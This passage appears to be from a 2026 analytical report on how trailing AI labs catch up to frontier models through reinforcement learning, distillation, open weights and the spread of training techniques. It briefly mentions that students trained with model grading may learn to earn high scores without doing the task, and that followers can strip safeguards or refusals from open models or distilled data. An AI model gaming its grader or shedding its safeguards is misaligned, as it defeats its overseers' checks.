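The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the original did poorly, notably puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. In Yang's results for a later version, ProRL v2, whether the model solved new physics problems depends on how unfinished problems are counted. Yang does not treat them as problems the original model could not solve,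 because it might have solved them with more space. Counted this way, the whole gain came from finishing within the length limit. If unfinished problems are treated as ones the original model could not solve, new solutions account for 6.7 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test with puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the puzzles could not have been in the model's training data. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement, as the advantage formula predicts. The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for roughly 450 more steps, but then its score rose abruptly and it eventually solved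 all of them.

This is strong evidence that training can produce an ability that was practically absent from the starting model. But the ability was narrow. The team trained the model on 742 puzzles from the same family as the 100 test puzzles, and in a separate set of tasks, the trained models still failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The method also needs tasks that allow partial credit, which is easier to give in programming than in mathematics.

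Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed how a small model formed a new ability. They pretrained the model from scratch on single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it for reaching a goal. The hardest problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the permitted answer length. The pretrained model solved no problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut.

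The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, each with 40 problems, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a shortcut it had never needed in training, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases. Part of the starting model's failure came from the length limit, which ruled out the straightforward solution, but the shortcuts were still new and reusable.

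Pretraining still mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied what the small model saw in pretraining and found that shortcuts emerged only if it had seen simplifying steps one after another, not if the same proportion of them was scattered among other steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning combines what the base model has already learned.

A teacher can supply skills that the base model lacks. Cai and colleagues found the problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

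Evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts and the original solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each solved three that the other did not. Some of the five gains could therefore be chance, and the paper's claim that training "genuinely enlarges" what agents can do rests on few cases.

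Both sides can accept that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable in the usual short runs, and that it can build new procedures under favourable conditions. They still disagree about how often it builds new procedures outside purpose-built tasks, and about how many failed attempts should count as proof that an ability was absent. Experiments on small models also do not settle what happens when a leading developer spends millions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

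The dispute matters less to a follower with a small budget, because more reliability already helps them a great deal. If an agent has to get ten steps right in a row, raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 82%. A strong base model with unreliable abilities is therefore much more useful to the follower than a weak one that lacks them. Building a missing ability takes rewards for partial success, a teacher model or longer training, and the follower has to know which ability to aim for.

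### Weights, a fine-tuning service or prompts

A follower's choice of enhancements also depends on the kind of access it has to the base model.

| Enhancement | With the weights | Through a developer's fine-tuning service | With prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many attempts, with a verifier to pick one | Yes | Yes | Yes, within usage limits |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Yes | Yes, if the developer accepts the data | No |
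| Reinforcement learning with the follower's own reward | Yes | Only if the developer offers it | No |
| Changes to the training algorithm or the model's design | Yes | No | No |

Prompting alone can draw out a good deal of a model's ability. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by prompting it to reason in code. Someone who can check answers automatically can also benefit from a model's high pass@k by asking each question many times, without any training. But prompting can't permanently make a model use a rare ability more often, so the user has to repeat the prompting or sampling for every question.

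With a fine-tuning service, the follower sends examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own computers. The follower needs no chips and may be able to improve a stronger model than any it could download. But the developer chooses which models and methods to offer, can inspect the examples, and can refuse a customer or close the service. Researchers can't run most of the experiments described above through such a service, because those experiments require control over the rewards or the training algorithm.

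A follower who has the weights is free of these restrictions and can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The developer has no technical way to take back a copy. The argument from cheap enhancements therefore mostly assumes that the follower has access to the weights.

### The memory a large model needs

Permission to download a model is not enough if the follower has nowhere to run it. The Allen Institute's coding agent fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory because its 32 billion weights, at 16 bits or 2 bytes each, take up only 64 GB. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at only 4 bits per weight, it needs:

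2.8 × 10¹² weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

That leaves almost no space for the text the model is processing or intermediate results. Servers commonly hold eight such chips, so a practical installation would have at least 24. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. Even a model that activates few of its weights for each token, as V3 does, must keep the rest available for the next one. A follower can keep some of the weights in cheaper memory, but the model will then answer much more slowly.

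Training a model takes more memory than running it. Adjusting every weight by a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the direction of each change and a running history of past changes. For 2.8 trillion weights, that comes to about 45 terabytes, which requires 560 chips. Followers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, as Zhai and colleagues did with their much smaller model, but the frozen weights still have to be in memory.

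Small labs can rent this hardware for a few days. They can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, which is much cheaper than reserving two dozen chips but may only let them prompt it. The open models that individuals can modify at home are far smaller than the strongest ones available to download.

### Who supplies the weights

A few organisations release the strong open-weight models of 2026. The largest models come mainly from Chinese companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The French company Mistral releases the Devstral coding models, and the Allen Institute publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights.

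Research on cheap enhancements depends heavily on one of these suppliers. The Allen Institute's coding agent, the $14 reasoning model and Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning run all started from Qwen models. Yang's study covers 20 models from at least ten separately named projects. Four of its five smallest starting models have Qwen in their names, including two that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen models. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen as the default choice for reinforcement learning research. Commercial use is harder to count because a company can often build a product on an open model without saying which one.

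If these suppliers stopped releasing weights, followers could still apply new techniques to the models they had already downloaded, and so could malicious actors. Progress would probably slow as the techniques reached the limits of the base models, and the models' knowledge of the world would become dated. Followers might still reach today's frontier, but they would find it much harder to stay close to later frontier models built on new pretraining runs.

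Well-funded trailing labs would suffer least, since they pretrain their own models. Small labs would need a new supplier of base models. A government or a large foundation could afford the $2.75 million that the Allen Institute's 32-billion-weight model cost, so somebody could replace the smaller base models. Replacing a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more.

A partial withdrawal seems more likely than a complete one. A company could still publish small models while keeping its best one closed, or publish the best one a year late. Small labs would then have free but weaker base models, and they would depend more on stronger closed models for training examples.

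## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower that cannot download a strong model may still be able to use it as a teacher for distillation. The teacher can be a closed model if its developer sells access to it, so followers could benefit from the model without having its weights. They still need a base model to train as the student, but a weaker one might be enough.

### From prompts to a trained student

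*DeepSeek-R1* describes the process in detail. DeepSeek built a set of examples while training R1, then used the same set to train smaller models. It first collected prompts, mostly problems in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning problem, including its reasoning. DeepSeek kept only the correct answers and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples, and the company added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The whole set came to about 4.3 billion tokens.

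The last step is fine-tuning. At each point in the teacher's text, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training makes the teacher's actual token more probable. The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, p is the probability the student gave it, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, while one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. The student therefore learns most from the tokens it was least likely to write.

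Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gave to all possible tokens, including those it did not choose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models do not reveal these probabilities. Their customers can therefore train only on the text the models produce.

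Fine-tuning costs little once the examples exist. Training a 32-billion-weight student on one pass through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 6 FLOP per weight per token. That is roughly 0.02% of the estimated compute for pretraining Qwen2.5-32B. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for the $14 model, the training would take about 570 chip-hours and cost about $1,150, not including the cost of generating and checking the examples.

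### Answers, reasoning, grades and tasks

Followers can ask a teacher for several kinds of help, and the student learns something different from each.

If the follower collects only final answers, the student model's training data leaves out the steps that led to them. Final answers can be enough to teach a tone, a format or a set of short facts, but they are a poor way to teach multi-step work such as long division, let alone competition mathematics.

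Written-out reasoning gives the student a procedure it can try on new problems. The $14 reasoning model learned from such examples. Most developers of closed models now hide at least part of their models' reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Open-weight reasoning models show their reasoning in full, so a follower who wants to train on reasoning may be better off with an open teacher than a stronger closed one.

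A teacher can also score the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, instead of supplying answers for the student to copy. This is useful for work that no program can check, such as a written report, but the student may learn to get high scores without doing the task well. DeepSeek saw signs of this problem and used rewards based on a model's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Grading is also expensive when the teacher is a closed model whose provider charges for each answer, because the teacher has to grade every attempt. R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts.

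Finally, the teacher can write the tasks the student practises on, or the tests for them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that do not publish their tests. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases. It then used correct human solutions to remove faulty tests, and incorrect solutions to find the tests that caught mistakes. A teacher can do this without being able to solve the problems, so the student may become better at them than the teacher.

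### The ChatGPT imitations of 2023

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims on new imitations built from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion. The main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

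About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

However, the 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitations did not improve on tests of programming or general knowledge either. Adding more of the same data did not help, but using a larger base model did.

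The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitation models had learned to sound confident and organised without learning the facts, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors. GPT-4, which the team also used as a judge, showed the same bias.

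Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions and trained the LLaMA models on these alone. The larger model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a follower can copy a particular skill fairly easily, but broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous and far more varied set of examples. They thought open developers would gain more from building better base models. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher's judgements for reinforcement learning.

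### What R1's students learned

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on its 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The table compares two of them with the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The last row shows GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

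| Model | AIME 2024 | Doctoral-level science | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion weights | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone brought the 32-billion-weight model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size. Distillation improved the model much more. It is also far cheaper for a follower who can download the teacher or its examples, though this comparison excludes what DeepSeek had already spent on R1, the teacher.

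These results agree in important ways with those of Gudibande and colleagues, even though they appear to refute them. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and programming, and the largest gains came on tests of those subjects. That is closer to the narrow imitation that succeeded in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed. The smallest distilled model, for example, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but well below it on science questions, which also require a lot of knowledge.

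The ChatGPT conversations also contained mostly finished answers that nobody had checked, while DeepSeek's examples contained long reasoning that led to answers it had verified. DeepSeek used nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest imitation set. Its student models were stronger to begin with, having seen far more mathematics and code in pretraining, and may already have had much of the necessary ability. Because all of these things changed at once, we cannot tell from the two projects how much each one mattered. The $14 model succeeded with 1,000 examples, which suggests that quantity was not the main difference, at least for a strong base model.

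Distillation is a good way to train a capable base model to use the knowledge it already has, especially in subjects where a program can filter out the teacher's mistakes, but it does not seem to transfer broad knowledge well.

### Why a student rarely passes its teacher

All of R1's students scored below R1 on these tests, and the Allen Institute's coding agent scored below its teacher. The training objective makes this likely. A student that minimized the loss would assign the same probabilities as the teacher, including to the teacher's errors. Real students fall short of that because they train on a limited number of examples and often have fewer weights. They also make mistakes partway through a solution that the teacher did not make, and their training data has no examples of how to recover. Gudibande and colleagues describe imitations as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy.

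Filtering can raise that bound. If a teacher solves a certain type of problem in half its attempts, four independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 94% of the time. A follower who keeps only the correct solutions has better examples than the teacher's typical output, and a student trained on them could become more reliable than the teacher. The extra information comes from whatever checked the answers. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning after training on the teacher's examples.

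For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was a better model than its larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus, but he is inferring this from outside the company. If he is right, a Chinese lab could in principle surpass an American model it had learned from, although he considers this unlikely.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

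DeepSeek owned the teacher model in its experiment, but the political argument concerns labs that train on a competitor's outputs without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

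| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says the lab sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and alternative answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools |

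Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. If so, MiniMax wanted the newest teacher model available and had a system that could switch quickly.

This is one company's account. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attributions, based on technical records and, for some of them, confirmation from other companies. It did not publish those records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* recounts a similar accusation Anthropic made against Alibaba later in the year, involving 28.8 million interactions over six weeks.

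Even if the counts of the labs' queries are all accurate, they don't measure how much the labs' models improved. Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of these labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but gave no measurement of the effect.

Anthropic also warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The 2023 imitations, however, became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned from it to refuse some requests. A student inherits refusals only if the follower leaves them in the training set. A follower who collects only coding and tool-use examples will copy few refusals, and any follower can delete them.

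### The allegation about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model, on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in an early blind comparison preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. This early reception explains why K3's origins became an urgent question.

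Six days later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Fable was then Anthropic's recently released flagship. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation from American models. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer the outlet's request for comment.

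He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained some of Nvidia's newest chips and had used others in Thailand. If so, more computing power may have contributed to K3's strength, along with any copying.

The administration did not object to distillation itself. Kratsios called it legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes a policy of defending open-weight models while accusing Chinese companies of stealing technology.

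Many researchers were unconvinced by the US claims, citing a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to Xinmei Shen's (2026) South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judged that Fable probably came out too late for its use as a teacher to have affected K3. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to affect it.

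The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable's outputs shaped K3's pretraining. The timing is weaker evidence against a late round of fine-tuning, which can be short. However, Lambert says fine-tuning on a teacher's examples usually comes near the start of a long post-training process, so a lab that received them in the final weeks would have had little time to build on them.

The best public evidence for some kind of copying is that K3 has identified itself as Claude. Users shared a screenshot of one such answer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it did this in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes such misidentification in Chinese models to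 fine-tuning on Claude's outputs.

K3 could also have picked up Claude's answers from the web without Moonshot intending it. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add them deliberately, and Claude's answers are also widespread online. If Moonshot did train on Claude directly, we can't tell which version it used from K3 identifying itself as Claude. By February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude. The public evidence therefore makes it plausible that K3 learned from some Claude model, but it is weak evidence that the model was Fable, and it can't establish how much K3 gained.

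China's Ministry of Commerce completely rejected the accusation. In a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the American claims "lack any actual evidence". It pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry is not a neutral party, and it gave no evidence for its claim about American companies.

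### How much the teacher's outputs contribute

In his reply to Anthropic's February post, Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns together totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, and he thought a set ten times that size would be reasonable. So the two labs could have collected enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. He still doubted that this was a crucial factor, because a lab training on another model's outputs has to work out which ones help. Examples from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand.

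He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter for a model like V4. His conclusion is probably right, because some of the requests were for grades or politically acceptable wording, and V4 went through extensive reinforcement learning of its own. But the number of exchanges alone does not prove it. At the length he assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to teach R1's students.

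The disagreement is mainly about that later training. In his summer essay, Lambert argues that distillation matters mostly in an early round of fine-tuning, where it gives the model habits of reasoning to develop. The developer still has to generate and filter more data afterwards and do extensive reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a lab moves into a subject where its model is weak, such as research-level physics problems, on which American labs are far ahead. Elsewhere, he thinks it is becoming less important as developers put more effort into later stages.

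Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case in a 2026 blog post. He argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, so another model's outputs cannot replace them. A lab's main difficulties at that stage are finding varied tasks, building graders that the model cannot trick and keeping the training software working. Access to another lab's model does not solve the last of these problems and may not solve the others. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, much as American labs pay theirs. Millidge thinks they prefer models because models are much cheaper. His own company also distils, so he has experience of the practice and some interest in defending it.

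He cites R1-Zero as proof that a teacher is unnecessary, and DeepSeek's results largely support him. R1-Zero was not given the worked examples that R1 had before its reinforcement learning, yet it came within two percentage points of R1 on the 2024 AIME. The gap was much larger on contest programming, where R1-Zero was rated 1444 and R1 was rated 2029. But R1's extra training included more than those initial examples, many of which came from R1-Zero rather than from another company's model.

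R1-Zero also had some outside help, because V3's pretraining data contained OpenAI answers. DeepSeek ran a cleaner test with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before any company released a reasoning model like o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A different Qwen model of the same size, trained on R1's outputs, scored 55.5%. Reinforcement learning could therefore develop reasoning without a reasoning model's outputs, but for a small model it produced much weaker results than training on those outputs.

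The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Anthropic emphasises the time and money that distillation saves, while Lambert and Millidge emphasise what produces the final level of performance. A lab that would have reached the same level by itself six months later has gained six months from its teacher, but no lasting ability. Distillation could therefore save a great deal of work even if reinforcement learning accounts for most of the finished model's ability.

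For a lab short of chips, the compute that distillation saves may matter more than any knowledge gained from the teacher model. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the examples. A lab could produce and filter similar data on its own chips, but that would leave fewer for training.

He also questions whether followers need the strongest closed models. Teams that publish their full methods, including his own, have struggled to improve their results with stronger teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model. If this holds generally, cutting off access to a few American models would do less than Anthropic hopes. Small labs would be in a better position than one would think from the argument over Claude, since they can already distil from open-weight teachers without breaking anyone's terms of service.

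### Training with and without the teacher

An experiment could directly measure how much a stronger model's outputs contribute. Researchers would take one base model, with as little AI-generated text in its pretraining data as possible, and first train four copies of it on different data: the model's own filtered attempts, solutions written by human experts, solutions from an open-weight teacher, and solutions from a leading closed model. They would then train all four copies with the same reinforcement learning, tasks and compute, testing them at intervals on new problems.

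The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning would help to interpret the results. If the closed teacher only gives its student a head start, that student should score higher at first, but all four curves should approach the same ceiling. If its student has a higher ceiling, the teacher has contributed something that further training does not replace. The curves would also show how much compute a teacher saves. For example, if a version reached a 60% success rate after 10,000 chip-hours with a teacher and 30,000 without one, the teacher would have saved 20,000 chip-hours.

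The problems should include a subject in which the base model almost never succeeds. Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward there, so a teacher should help most. Existing experiments come close to this design but do not match it. DeepSeek compared distillation alone with reinforcement learning alone, but did not test whether the distilled model would keep its lead if both models then received the same reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues combined the two methods and found that a teacher's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve, but their training runs were much smaller than a trailing lab's would be.

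Four runs would cost about $800,000 at the published price of R1-Zero's training, not including fees for the closed teacher model or any repeat runs to rule out chance. The labs that Anthropic accused may already have much of the answer in their own training records.

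## How techniques spread, and how fast

Training on a teacher model's outputs gives a follower some of that model's capabilities, but learning the technique behind the model lets the follower apply it to every base model it later obtains. The premise that new techniques reach followers quickly refers to this knowledge of the technique.

Technique lag is the time from the first public demonstration of a technique to an independent, working reproduction of it. It can be much shorter than the capability lag. A student might get a new training method working on a small model within a week but never have the chips to match the model that introduced it. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimates the capability lag, expecting the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones.

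### What each channel carries

Papers and technical reports describe the idea, the algorithm and often the settings. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed, Ben Cottier (2022) estimated that publishing all of a model's training settings reduces the compute needed to reproduce it by about 8%. Developers share less of their data. DeepSeek described R1's algorithm and reward system but did not release the training data or the full configurations (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*). Reports also tend to leave out what failed, though DeepSeek did report that tree search and rewards for individual reasoning steps had not worked.

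Open code saves followers from having to write their own software, and small teams gain the most from it. Cottier guessed that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months when it tried to reproduce GPT-3, and delayed Meta by only two weeks. Followers who have training code still need data and chips, but a scaffold is almost entirely code, so publishing that code gives away nearly the whole technique.

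Techniques can spread by accident. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its scaffold for programming (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The developer instructkr (2026), in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, describes starting an open rewrite the same day and claims that 50,000 GitHub users bookmarked it within two hours of publication. The project's description gives no benchmark scores, and popularity is not evidence that the rewrite works as well as the original. The leak did not include the weights of Claude, the model that the scaffold runs.

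People who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as how to recognise a training run that is about to fail and which of several plausible fixes to try first. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. Knowledge also spreads between people who stay in their jobs. Lambert describes Silicon Valley researchers trading technical secrets with friends after work, while Chinese labs share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's models. Departing staff can't take their old employer's computing hardware, though, and can't lawfully take its data.

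Cottier roughly estimated that in 2022, four people with two years of combined experience in training large models could reproduce GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute, because they could afford some failed runs. With $2 million, he thought only the top three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to do it.

A product can show other developers that an approach is worth funding, even if its maker explains nothing. Google and DeepMind, which were separate labs at the time, already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size until they learned it from the publicity about GPT-3. He ranks that publicity above sponsored compute and open software among the things that sped up the spread.

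### Two years to reproduce GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Within seven months, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not announce it until December 2021. An observer relying on publications would have thought the know-how was spreading much more slowly than it was.

Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, and it took 23 months. Cottier counted a replication as successful if its benchmark performance was within 2% of the original's, and OPT-175B only just qualified. EleutherAI had also tried but had not succeeded by the time he wrote.

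Missing knowledge explains little of this 23-month delay. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings, and Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million with trial runs and experiments. The corresponding estimates for OPT-175B are $1.7 million and $6 million, lower partly because Meta had newer chips. The delay also includes however long Meta waited before deciding to build the model.

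GPT-3 fits the argument about cheap enhancements poorly because its technique, large-scale pretraining, is inherently expensive. It is still a useful comparison because a follower who knows how to use a technique may need years to assemble the money and people, and an enhancement that needs a large cluster could spread just as slowly.

### Reasoning models: four months, then four days

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more time to think, but it published no algorithm or data and hid the model's full reasoning. In late November, about ten weeks later, DeepSeek and Alibaba each released a preview of a reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its training. Because OpenAI had not described its method, outsiders could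 not tell whether DeepSeek had reproduced it or reached a similar result another way.

The first small reproduction of R1-Zero came within days of the paper. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dated their minimal version, *TinyZero*, 24 January. Their sample settings train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on two graphics processors, using Countdown, the arithmetic game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. They used veRL, an open package that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had started, so they did not have to write the training software. The technique spread in four days, but *TinyZero* reproduced its effect in one narrow game and did not reproduce R1's general ability.

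At a larger scale the published method was not enough. *DAPO* (2025) describes an attempt by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reached 47% on the 2024 AIME with that model. The team's first run, using the GRPO algorithm as published, reached only 30%. It then made five changes, one after another:

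| Change | Problem it addressed | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Training penalised sound reasoning for being long | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | The model settled too early on near-identical answers | 38% |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | The model had no warning before it ran out of space | 41% |
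| Weight every token equally, instead of every answer | Each token in a long answer counted for too little | 42% |
| Replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | Such problems give the algorithm nothing to learn from | 50% |

The second change, small but decisive, was to loosen GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. Under a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model hardly explores unusual steps. The team raised the limit to 28%. The last change deals with the zero advantages described earlier.

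*DAPO* appeared on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1, along with its code and 17,000 training problems. Its final model needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. Other groups had also struggled to repeat DeepSeek's results, and the DAPO team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. The team worked quickly, but it included one of the world's largest technology companies. Each training step used 8,192 attempts, far more than a project with two graphics processors could handle.

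R1's distilled models were easier to match, because anyone could download R1 and have it write new examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues list two projects that matched them within about 100 days. Starting from Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights, the projects scored 72.7% and 73.0% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as the 72.6% scored by DeepSeek's own distilled model. However, they had to reconstruct the process for preparing the training data. One of them, Light-R1, began with a million mathematics problems, had a small model attempt them, and kept about 76,000 of the hard ones. It later selected about 3,000 even harder problems for a second round of training.

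Some reproductions may look better than they are. Of the projects that Zhang, Deng and colleagues surveyed, only Light-R1 and one other reported properly removing problems that appear in popular benchmarks from their training data. The Light-R1 team found that several open datasets contained problems from MATH-500.

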